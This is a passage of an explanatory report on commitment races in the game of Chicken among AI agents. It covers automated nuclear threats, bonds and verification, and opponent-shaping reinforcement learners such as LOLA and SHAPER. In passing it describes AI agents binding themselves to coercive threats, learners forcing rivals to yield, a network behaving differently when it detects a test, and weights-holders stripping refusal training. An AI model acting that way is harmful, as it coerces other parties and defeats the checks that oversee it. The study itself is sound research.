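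An agent binds itself first if it settles its own commitments before it learns about the other agent's, even if it doesn't act earlier in time. It can learn about the other's commitments just by thinking. Suppose agent A works out that B is the kind of agent that will have bound itself to go straight. A's best choice is then to swerve. If A had bound itself to go straight before considering the question, and B could predict this, B would have swerved instead. So each agent has a reason to commit before it thinks about the other's likely commitments, which is when it knows least about what could go wrong.

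Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Both rules are reasonable, but they can produce different divisions. When the systems meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they end up in all-out war.

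People seldom fight to the death over commitments like these. Kokotajlo replies that people also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do it by altering its code. He does not claim that disaster is the default outcome, and says he is not certain that the problem is a big one. The argument also depends on opponents being able to believe such a commitment, which is a separate question about machines. (Reinforcement learners can get a similar effect without binding themselves, if one keeps going straight until the other learns to yield.)

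### Leaving commitments open to revision

An agent that has bound itself too early might be allowed to reconsider. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin explore this idea with a game of Chicken in which an agent, Alice, faces an opponent that predicts her perfectly. Alice plans to go straight whatever happens, and expects the opponent to foresee this and swerve. The opponent goes straight anyway. Until then, Alice had not considered that some opponents might go straight regardless of what she does.

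A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan and risks a crash, while an open-minded Alice asks what she would have committed to at the start if she had thought of such opponents. With the payoffs in the paper, she swerves if she would have put the chance of meeting such an opponent above 10%. In the working example, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%, because her payoff from a crash is only 2 lower than from yielding. If the crash payoff is −20, the threshold falls to 5/27, or about 19%.

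However, an ordinary opponent can exploit Alice's open-mindedness by going straight, because it foresees that she will back down. Suppose the crash payoff is −20 and a fifth of opponents never yield. If Alice is closed-minded, she crashes in 20% of games and averages 1.6. An open-minded Alice never crashes and averages 2, but she yields to the four fifths of opponents who would otherwise have yielded to her. Macé and colleagues still prefer the open-minded policy, which makes the game safer and leaves Alice slightly better off, though most of the benefit goes to her opponents.

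If both sides can revise their commitments after a clash, they face a new problem, since each would rather the other gave way. Schelling also noticed that both sides want to undo a failed commitment but disagree about how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes. In a later model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, where commitments wear off over time, the two sides always reach an agreement, but only after a delay. That is much better than a crash if waiting does little harm, but it is of little help when a crash is imminent.

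### Refusing to reward exploitation

Another response is to make commitment unprofitable. If you yield to a committed opponent with probability y, the opponent expects 7y, compared with 4.67 if neither of you commits. The two are equal at y = 2/3, so the opponent gains nothing by committing if you go straight a third of the time. You would go straight equally often in the mixed equilibrium, so you can remove the advantage of commitment by playing as if you hadn't noticed it. If you go straight slightly more often, the opponent does worse by committing than if neither of you had committed.

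The people in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment came close to this without any such plan, since about a third of receivers went straight even against senders who were almost certain to go straight. The payoffs differed from those in the working example, but opponents like these would make commitment roughly worthless in that example.

The policy prevents commitments only if the opponent knows about it beforehand and responds to it. Against an opponent that has already committed, you crash in a third of games, and your average payoff falls from 2 to 1.33. The policy is itself a commitment, since yielding would always be better for you once you face an opponent that can't swerve. So you have the same reason as everyone else to adopt it early.

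Agents may also disagree about what counts as exploitation, as the two systems in Kokotajlo's example did. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to bargain in similar enough ways to avoid this. He adds that agents who make conditional commitments still have an incentive to limit how far their choices depend on the other side's. The harm conflict would do does not guarantee peace either, because an agent may think the risk worth taking before it knows what the other will do. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

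Milder punishments can limit the damage from small disagreements. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests a rule for dividing a pie. Suppose each side demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. But the losses grow quickly as the demands overlap more. With demands of 55% each, both get 35%, and at 60% both get only 20%.

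### Whether agents can really bind themselves so early

The same post argues that agents don't have to hurry. An agent needs to settle its commitments before it examines the other side's, but it can delay that examination and think for as long as it likes. The agents that win commitment races in thought experiments are often so simple that anyone can see they will never yield. According to the post, such an agent would either be too stupid to have any power or have been built by a smarter one. In the second case, opponents could refuse to look at what the smarter agent had built until they had settled their own demands.

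This is a good objection to the claim that agents must rush to commit. It is weaker if an agent can't avoid anticipating what others will do, and the post's author came to doubt that an agent could always avoid this. A few days later, the author also reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument.

The flaw involves an exception to the policy of never yielding. Suppose an agent yields only to opponents that committed before they could have known about the exception. If many agents make this exception, an agent that commits early, without knowing about it, wins, and the race to commit first may begin again. The exception seems harmless because it can't have encouraged those opponents to commit, and yielding to them avoids a crash.

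Today's AI agents are less able to bind themselves than the agents in these arguments, because developers can retrain them and users can give them new instructions. But in a fast encounter, nobody may be able to step in before the agent acts. Schelling described a messenger sent to deliver an offer with a time limit, from so far away that nobody can change the messenger's instructions before the offer expires. An agent with fixed instructions and a few seconds to act is in much the same position, even if its developer could rewrite it the next day.

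## Whether a machine's commitment can be believed

A player who has promised to go straight still has a reason to swerve at the last moment. The player can try to remove this weakness by handing the decision to a program, which carries out its instructions however bad the result. But the opponent usually sees only a claim about the program. The owner may have misdescribed it or copied it incorrectly, and may still be able to change or override it.

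A threat can work even if the other side partly doubts it. Suppose A announces that a machine will keep it going straight, and B thinks there is a probability d that A will swerve after all if B keeps going. If the crash payoff is 0, B's average payoff is 7d for going straight and 2 for swerving, so B yields only if d is below 2/7, or about 29%. If the crash payoff is −20, B yields as long as d is below 22/27, or about 81%. When a crash would be that bad, A could keep an override that works most of the time and still make an effective threat.

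Because a commitment can work even when the other side has some doubt about it, agents also have a reason to bluff. A bare claim to have a committed machine is cheap talk. If half of these claims are genuine and B can't tell which, B does best in the working example by going straight every time, and half of the encounters end in a crash. Both sides then do worse than they would without communicating.

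### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will face only if they back down, such as the anger of voters. They can also sink costs by paying immediately, whatever happens next, as when a government spends money on mobilising troops.

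Tying hands changes which action is best for an agent, and losing face after a public threat can do the same. Suppose A makes a deposit that it loses if it swerves. If the deposit is above 2, A does better by going straight than by swerving against an opponent who goes straight. With a crash payoff of −20, the deposit must be above 22.

A sunk cost lowers all of A's payoffs equally, so it can only work by showing what kind of player A is. This can be difficult in Chicken. Suppose some players are tough because a crash is worth 3 to them instead of 0, and opponents swerve only for players who have paid for a signal. The signal raises a tough player's payoff from 3 to 7 and an ordinary player's from 2 to 7. The ordinary player gains more, so any price that deters ordinary players also deters tough ones. Sunk costs are informative if tough players value winning enough to gain more from the signal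 than ordinary players do. If winning were worth 12 to tough players, they would gain 9, and a price of 6 would deter only ordinary players.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Slantchev (2005) replied in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning a war, and that this makes bluffing possible. An automated weapon also combines the two. The money spent on it is a sunk cost, and the automation ties the owner's hands only while the owner can't switch it off.

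### The Soviet Dead Hand

The best-known attempt to automate a nuclear threat is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe it in *Delegating Destruction*, the system, once activated, monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

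The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone who didn't know about it. Experts have published articles about it only since the early 1990s, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says Soviet officials kept it secret because they feared that the United States would disable it, and because they had built it "to deter themselves". Leaders who are sure that their country can retaliate have less reason to launch on a warning that may be false. A secret commitment can therefore make its owner more patient, even though it cannot make an opponent yield.

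In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false computer warning of an American attack, judged it an error and did not pass it on. But people don't always overrule a machine when they should. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2003 accident in Iraq in which an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

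### How people respond to automated threats

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. In their preregistered survey experiments, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. The first version of the threat is ambiguous and does not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, Putin explicitly threatens a nuclear strike but keeps control of the decision. In the third, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

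The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public. All read the ambiguous version, then half read one explicit version and half read the other. After the ambiguous threat, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

Respondents put the chance of a nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. More of them strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated (20%, compared with 10.9%). They also thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely under the automated threat.

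A second study of about 1,060 people left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third study put all three versions to 117 Members of Parliament:

| | Ambiguous | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
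| Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible than the one under Putin's control, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have expected backing down to be easier to justify to voters.

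Explicit threats also caused a public backlash. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made people see Russia as more threatening, support higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more. Automating the threat did not significantly add to this backlash, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat was already alarming enough.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked respondents to judge a written scenario. It removed most of the doubt about the machine by stating that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". The results suggest what a commitment might achieve once others believe it, but they don't show whether others would believe it. The paper acknowledges that governments would have an incentive to bluff, and would be unlikely to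 share source code in which an enemy might find a weakness.

Effects of this size would not make automation safer. The MPs put the chance of a strike at about 39% if NATO crossed the line while Putin was in control. If they were right, a machine that always carried out the threat would reduce nuclear strikes only if it prevented more than 61% of the crossings that would otherwise happen. In the first public survey, 42% to 47% of respondents supported crossing the line even after an explicit threat, so automation fell far short of that.

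### What an AI agent could show

An AI agent could let others inspect its code. Anyone who knows the programming language can read a ten-line program and see that it always goes straight. But a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way.

An opponent with a copy of the network's weights could test whether it swerves. If the network goes straight in all 300 of 300 independent trials, the opponent can be 95% confident that it swerves less than 1% of the time in such trials. But the real encounter may differ from the trials, and the network may behave differently if it can detect a test. The opponent could also use its copy to search for inputs that make the network yield, so the owner has a good reason not to share the weights.

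The owner may also change the network after the inspection. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular output came from a particular network without revealing the weights, but such a proof doesn't show what the network will do next, or that the owner won't replace it. Patell and Guest add that a rival would need to know that there are no hidden systems, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power.

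It may be better to have a short, fixed program control the agent's final move instead of the network. Opponents would then need to check only that program and the hardware running it. This works best if the program's decision depends on something simple to determine. Patell and Guest compare a weapon that disables itself outside a permitted area, which only has to determine its location, with one that fires only after an enemy attack. The second has to detect whether an attack has taken place, and both sides have reasons to deceive it.

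Posting a bond avoids the need to understand the agent's network. The agent's owner gives money or other assets to a third party and loses them if the agent breaks its commitment. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) calls such costs reducible, because the signaller pays at the start but can recover some of the cost by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, whereas reducible costs helped even when they were low.

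A bond shows that the owner wants the agent to keep its commitment, but the agent may still break it, because a network can make a mistake however much its owner stands to lose. Patell and Guest identify other difficulties when a powerful state posts the bond. The state could wait until it gets the assets back and then break its promise, or it could seize them by force. The right amount is also hard to set, since a sum that seems large today may be trivial to a country that has grown rich through AI.

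A record of past conduct is easier to provide, but it is evidence only about the same model in similar conditions and at similar stakes. In Payne's crises, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. Owners could also discard an agent with a bad record and start again under a new name. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, which would make this harder.

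### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest focus mainly on promises of restraint. They consider a future in which other countries fear that the United States will gain a decisive advantage from AI and use it to threaten their survival, and might attack first to prevent this. They accept that such fears are dangerous and hard to calm, though they say it is unclear whether AI could provide such an advantage.

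Sunk costs would not help much, because an aggressive state would incur them too, wait until it had the advantage and then use it. Tying hands can work if the penalty for using the advantage is at least as large as the gain. In Patell and Guest's basic model, aggressive and restrained states then both accept the penalty and keep their promise, so the rival never learns which kind it faces but does not need to.

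The penalty must still be large enough after the balance of power shifts, when other countries may have little ability to impose it. The state's intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or power changes the existing ones. AI agents have a similar problem, since a developer can retrain an agent after it sincerely makes a promise.

A more drastic approach is to remove the option, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, a country might build only AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that does refuse might still help build a successor that doesn't. Making the restriction last through every later generation would be technically very difficult and could stop developers from correcting a mistake.

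Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very hard to achieve if rivals are certain that the United States will gain the advantage and want to use it. If rivals are unsure, several weaker measures together might reassure them enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance might also only need to last until the rivals catch up.

Reassurance helps in this case because the rival would otherwise attack out of fear. In Chicken, it prevents a crash only by putting the promiser at a disadvantage, just as opponents in Payne's games pressured GPT-5.2 because they knew it was restrained.

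### Threats and promises use the same tools

Hammond and colleagues warn that credible commitments can help both cooperation and extortion. An AI system that can prove it will erase private information is easier to trust with secrets. But ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore files after payment. Banning threats but allowing promises would therefore not prevent extortion, because the extortionist needs the victim to believe both.

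In the working example, a promise to swerve needs a smaller bond than a threat to go straight. If a player forfeits the bond by going straight, an amount slightly above 1 makes swerving the best choice, whatever the opponent does. That amount is enough however bad the crash is, whereas the bond needed to back a threat rises from 2 to 22 when the crash payoff falls from 0 to −20. A service that holds bonds for AI agents could also refuse those that reward going straight.

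Neither player wants to post a bond guaranteeing that it will swerve. If both post one, both swerve and get 6 each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium and expect 4.67 each. Each player is therefore better off not posting a bond, whatever the other does, which makes the choice a Prisoner's Dilemma. If players can make only unconditional commitments, they are thus more likely to make threats than promises in Chicken, even when everyone can verify both.

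## Reinforcement learners that push their opponents to yield

A player can make an opponent yield without a bond, sealed program or message if the opponent learns from experience. When one player keeps going straight, the other learns that going straight leads to crashes and starts to swerve. Reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour to earn more reward, can push each other to yield in this way, and researchers have designed some to do so.

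### Learners that ignore each other's learning

The simplest method trains each agent as if the other were a fixed part of its surroundings. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this assumption holds only while the other agent isn't learning. Suppose agents A and B play the working example repeatedly, with A going straight with probability a and B with probability b. A's expected payoff is 6 + a − 4b − 3ab. This payoff changes with a at a rate of 1 − 3b, so A gains by going straight more often if b is below 1/3 and less often if b is above it. After each round, each agent adjusts its probability by a small step in the direction that raises its own expected payoff.

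Two such learners almost never stay at the mixed equilibrium. If a starts at 0.35 and b at 0.30, A's rate is 0.10 and B's is −0.05, so A goes straight more often and B less often. Each change strengthens the other, until A always goes straight and B always swerves. Any initial gap grows this way, even if both agents start out going straight most of the time. The crashes stop, but the agent that started out going straight slightly more often gets 7 and the other gets 2.

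Language models trained by reinforcement learning can settle in the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents on repeated Chicken, using Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The agents could choose actions but not send messages. In all ten training runs, one agent ended up yielding to the other.

### Anticipating the opponent's next step

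Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner, known as LOLA, that takes account of how its own behaviour affects what the opponent learns. It assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner about to take one step, and aims for a high payoff after that step. If V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected payoffs, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that control their behaviour, player 1's update is

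change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ is player 1's step size and η is the step size it assumes for the opponent. The first term is the ordinary learner's update, and the second is the look-ahead term.

The look-ahead term is easy to work out in the working example if the agents adjust their probabilities directly. B's rate is 1 − 3a, so each unit of increase in a lowers B's next step by 3η. Each unit of decrease in b is worth 4 + 3a to A. Multiplying these together gives 3η(4 + 3a), so A's update is

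change in a = δ[(1 − 3b) + η(12 + 9a)]

The look-ahead term is always positive, so it always pushes A towards going straight.

Suppose both agents start at the mixed equilibrium, B is an ordinary learner, and all the step sizes are 0.1. An ordinary learner in A's place would leave a unchanged, because 1 − 3b is zero. The look-ahead term instead raises a from 0.33 to 0.48. A gains nothing from this at first, since both actions still have the same expected payoff against B. But B now does better by swerving, so its next step lowers b from 0.33 to 0.29. A's expected payoff rises from 4.67 to 4.91, while B's falls to 3.94. After three more steps, A always goes straight and B always swerves. The chance of a crash rises from 11% to 14% after the first step, then falls to zero.

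A has in effect made a commitment without sending a message or binding itself. B adapts to what A already does, so it doesn't have to believe anything about A's future behaviour. This works only if B keeps learning, and that learning depends on the risk of crashing.

Foerster and colleagues were aiming for more cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners usually learn to defect, but two LOLA learners cooperated by learning tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. In Chicken, the same ability to anticipate an opponent's learning lets one learner take advantage of another.

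### When both learners push

If A and B are both LOLA learners, each has a look-ahead term that pushes it towards going straight. When both always go straight, the ordinary term pulls each towards swerving with a strength of 2, while the look-ahead term pushes the other way with a strength of 21η. Both therefore keep going straight if η is above 2/21. For an agent that always yields to an opponent going straight, the pull towards swerving is again 2, but the push towards going straight is only 12η, so it keeps yielding as long as η is below 1/6.

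| Step size each assumes for the other | Where the two learners can settle |
|---|---|
| Below 0.095 | One always yields |
| 0.095 to 0.167 | One always yields, or they crash every time |
| Above 0.167 | They crash every time |

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to agents "accelerating forwards" in the expectation that the opponent will respond. Each agent acts as if the other were about to give way, and neither does. The paper proposes a corrected method, SOS, which weakens the look-ahead term when it would do harm.

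The problem also appeared in experiments in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), where LOLA tended to go straight in Chicken after a single update. This worked against most learning opponents, but LOLA did very badly against a copy of itself, scoring −85.96. The paper introduced M-FOS, which learns by trial and error how to influence an opponent throughout that opponent's learning. M-FOS did worse against LOLA than against other opponents until it could also learn its starting policy, after which it scored 0.5. An agent that can choose its starting policy doesn't have to let LOLA move first, and moving first is also the advantage that agents compete for in a commitment race.

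### Learners that can see each other's policies

The main obstacle to commitment in the previous section was that opponents may not be able to check it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) removed this obstacle by letting each agent predict exactly how the other would act against it. To prevent an endless loop of predictions, each agent had to act without predicting at least one time in a thousand. The agents played single rounds of Chicken and updated their policies after each one. If one agent went straight and the other swerved, they scored 40 and 0 respectively. Each scored 30 if both swerved and -30 if they crashed.

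Every agent had the same actual step size, 1. Hutter varied only η, the step size that each agent assumed for its opponent. The table gives the average payoff to the agent in each row after 1,000 updates, when both were LOLA learners:

| Agent's η | Opponent's η = 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
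| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

An agent with η = 3 usually made an agent with η = 1 yield, but agents that looked much further ahead, with η = 10 or 30, nearly always yielded to those with η = 1 or 3. Hutter suggests that a very high η fails because the agent assumes its opponent will keep moving in its current direction for longer than it does. In one example with SOS learners, the winner moved towards going straight whatever it predicted, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

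A developer entering an agent in this contest would do best with η at or near 3, whatever the other developer chose. If both choose 3, their agents average 21.2 each, little more than the 20 they would get if a coin toss decided who yielded. Two agents with η = 3 cooperated almost every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where seeing each other's policies solves the problem of trust, but seeing them doesn't settle who should yield in Chicken.

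The outcome also depended on whether the learners used an approximate or an exact update. The LOLA update above is a first-order approximation, which extrapolates linearly from the agents' current behaviour. Hutter mostly used exact versions, which calculate the payoff after the opponent's whole predicted step. With these, two LOLA learners with the same η usually ended with one yielding, though at some intermediate values of η they most often both swerved. With the first-order versions and a large η, both went straight. SOS also failed in this way, although its designers had meant to prevent this.

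Giving the agents memory helped somewhat. When Hutter let them play a repeated game and react to the previous round instead of predicting each other, they both swerved more often across a wide range of η.

### Learners with consistent assumptions

LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, investigated whether correcting this mistake would help. They call two learning rules consistent if each is the right rule to follow given the rule the other agent actually uses. Higher-order LOLA is one way to seek consistency. Each agent assumes that the other is a LOLA learner, or a LOLA learner that assumes it faces another LOLA learner, and so on, but these calculations do not always converge. Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, trains neural networks to find a consistent pair of rules directly.

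In their version of Chicken, each player lost 100 points in a crash. If only one player yielded, that player lost just one point and the other gained one. At a high look-ahead rate (0.5), first-order LOLA and SOS crashed. COLA, higher-order LOLA and exact LOLA swerved, as did competitive gradient descent, which anticipates the opponent's next step without trying to influence it.

The straight-line approximation looks like a better explanation for these crashes than inconsistent assumptions, which agrees with Hutter's results. Willi and colleagues scored how inconsistent each method was, with zero being perfect. At this look-ahead rate, COLA scored 0.03 and SOS 475. Competitive gradient descent scored 2,330 and fourth-order LOLA 4,320, yet both swerved. Exact LOLA also swerved, even though it makes the same false assumption about its opponent as first-order LOLA.

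Mistaken assumptions still matter, because an agent that wrongly expects its opponent to give way has a reason to keep going. But consistency doesn't always help, since Willi and colleagues proved that in another simple game, even consistent learners can push each other away from stable outcomes that ordinary learners would keep. Their Chicken result also comes from an extreme game, where players have so much to lose and so little to win that they go straight only 1% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. Near-constant swerving is therefore less impressive there than it would be in the working example.

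### What newer learners do

Garcia Segura and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can also learn to push their opponents to yield. They gave one of two Gemma agents a running count of past outcomes and trained it on its total reward over several rounds of the opponent's learning. This agent, the shaper, sharply cut its rate of swerving early in training and forced the other to yield in every run. The shaper's reward averaged 2.98 per round and its opponent's 1.01, whereas two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 each because either could end up with the higher reward. The shaper did almost as well against opponents that initially swerved only a quarter of the time. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past rounds did not have the same effect.

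In this experiment, the ability to push changed which learner yielded but did little to make the outcome safer, because one of two ordinary learners would have ended up yielding anyway. The danger comes when two shapers play each other, which Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, using a tournament between seven kinds of learner. In their version of Chicken, a player scored 4 for going straight when the other swerved, 3 when both swerved, 1 for swerving when the other went straight, and 0 in a crash. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and the learners could update between matches. The table shows the average reward per round for the learner in each row, covering four opponent-shaping methods and an ordinary learner. SHAPER is a successor to M-FOS, and POLA is a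 refinement of LOLA.

| | Against an ordinary learner | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against LOLA | Against POLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.91 | – | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.26 | – | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| LOLA | 3.18 | 0.11 | 0.06 | – | 0.40 |
| POLA | 3.87 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.51 | – |
| Ordinary learner | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.34 | 1.04 |

All four shapers did well against the ordinary learner but very badly against each other, and a thousand rounds of experience didn't teach them to back down. Any round without a crash gives the two players a combined payoff of at least 5, so these figures imply that every pair of different shapers crashed in at least 82% of rounds. SHAPER and POLA crashed in about 97%. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, players crash in 25% of rounds and average 2 each.

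The ordinary learner came second in the tournament, ahead of all four learners that push, because it yielded to them while they crashed into each other. When Lee and colleagues first ran the tournament, without SHAPER, the ordinary learner came fourth of six. Pushing does better than yielding when most opponents yield, but worse when most of them push, as the payoffs of Chicken would suggest.

Lee and colleagues think M-FOS and SHAPER crashed so often because they had trained only against ordinary learners. They found their own learning rule, DUOS, through automated training against a mixture of opponents, including copies of itself. DUOS uses only its own payoffs and what it observes during play. Although they trained it on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 2.92 per round in Chicken against copies of itself, close to the 3 each player gets when both always swerve. During training against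 copies, DUOS received credit for the pair's average payoff and not just its own, which probably helped.

DUOS did not yield to M-FOS or SHAPER, however, and mostly crashed into them. Lee and colleagues then trained a second version on Chicken itself, and this one gave way. The payoffs imply that its crash rate against M-FOS was about 3% of rounds, compared with 92% for the first version. The two versions compare as follows in the tournament without SHAPER:

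| | Trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma | Trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per round | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| Rank out of six | 1st | 3rd |
| Reward against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS's average in the tournament | 1.60 | 2.31 |
| Exploitability (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The second version earned more and crashed less, but it fell in the ranking because yielding helped its rivals even more. A developer who wants to top a leaderboard would choose the more dangerous agent. The last row measures how much more than tit-for-tat an opponent could gain by training specifically against each version. The yielding version is far easier to exploit, so a developer who expects such opponents has another reason to prefer the one that crashes more.

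Lee and colleagues also trained a version only against copies of itself, and within 12 matches the copies learned to swerve, both at once. This would be enough to avoid crashes if everyone used the same agent. It is weak evidence about encounters between agents from rival developers, which are more likely to lead to a contest over who yields.

### Messages that learners invent

None of these experiments let the learners exchange messages, and the best-known studies of learned messages were not designed to test Chicken. So there is very little direct evidence on whether reinforcement learners would invent useful messages in this game.

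In the closest well-known study, which is about bargaining, Kris Cao and colleagues (2018) trained agents to divide a set of items. The agents could make proposals, which had a fixed meaning in the game, and exchange symbols that had no meaning at the start. Agents that received only their own reward learned to bargain through proposals, but only agents that shared their rewards learned to use the symbols effectively.

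Self-interested learners would face a similar problem in Chicken. If B has learned to swerve whenever A sends a certain symbol, A does best by sending it every time, so the symbol no longer gives B any information, as with the announcements in Farrell's model.

It can be hard to tell whether learners are communicating at all. In 2019, Ryan Lowe and colleagues distinguished between messages that inform, meaning that they help to predict what the sender observes or does, and messages that the other agent heeds. Researchers can test whether the receiver heeds a message by changing only the message and checking whether the receiver's behaviour changes. Lowe and colleagues found a case in which messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Lorè and colleagues used replays with altered messages to test whether language models heeded them.

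Suppose A goes straight a third of the time in the working example and always announces its action truthfully, so its messages are perfectly informative. If B ignores them and also goes straight a third of the time, they crash in 11% of games, the same rate as without messages. If B does the opposite of what A announces, they never crash. But if B copies A, they crash in 33% of games, even though B responds to every message. Passing both tests therefore shows that agents are communicating, but not that communicating makes them safer, which can only be judged from the crash rate.

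Newer work on populations of agents is more encouraging about communication, but it is also indirect evidence. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) simulates agents that exchange free messages before playing a social dilemma, a game in which individual and collective interests conflict. Cooperation survived even when agents sometimes tried strategies at random. However, the agents also interacted within a network, which can support cooperation in some games without any messages, so the result does not isolate the effect of communication.

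Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest that natural language could strengthen, weaken or change the way one agent shapes another. In Chicken, a warning might make shaping less dangerous, because an opponent that heeded it could yield without first experiencing a crash. But an opponent that heeds every warning is the easiest to exploit, and two shapers that ignore each other's warnings would crash as they do without communication.

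## Conditional commitments, contracts and cheaper forms of conflict

Players in Chicken have little reason to bind themselves to swerve if the other side may not do the same. A conditional commitment removes that risk. For example, you could bind yourself to the rule "I swerve if you are bound to swerve, and otherwise I go straight". If the other player binds itself to swerve, you both get 6, which is only 1 less for you than a successful flat threat to go straight. If it doesn't, it can get at most 2, which is the most it can ever get against a flat threat.

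The difference is bigger when both players commit at once, because two conditional rules are compatible while two flat threats end in a crash. The table below adds the conditional rule to the earlier game in which each player decides whether to commit. A player who waits sees the other's commitment too late to make its own, so it swerves.

| | Other waits | Other makes a flat threat | Other adopts the conditional rule |
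|---|---|---|---|
| You wait | 4.67, 4.67 | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |
| You make a flat threat | 7, 2 | 0, 0 (crash) | 0, 0 (crash) |
| You adopt the conditional rule | 7, 2 | 0, 0 (crash) | 6, 6 |

The conditional rule does as well as the flat threat in the first two columns and better in the third. If both players rule out the flat threat for this reason, the conditional rule is also better than waiting, so both adopt it and nobody crashes. When players could make only flat threats, they crashed in 31% of games. But a flat threat can still succeed, because a player who is sure of facing one gets 2 by waiting and 0 by adopting the conditional rule.

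The rule doesn't have to be so harsh. Suppose a player following it goes straight only with probability s against a player who hasn't adopted it. A player committed to going straight then has an expected payoff of 7(1 − s), which is less than the 6 it would get by adopting the rule as long as s is above 1/7. A player following the rule can therefore swerve in response to an unconditional threat almost six times in seven and still make the threat unprofitable. If the crash payoff is −20, s only has to be above 1/27.

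### Programs that read each other

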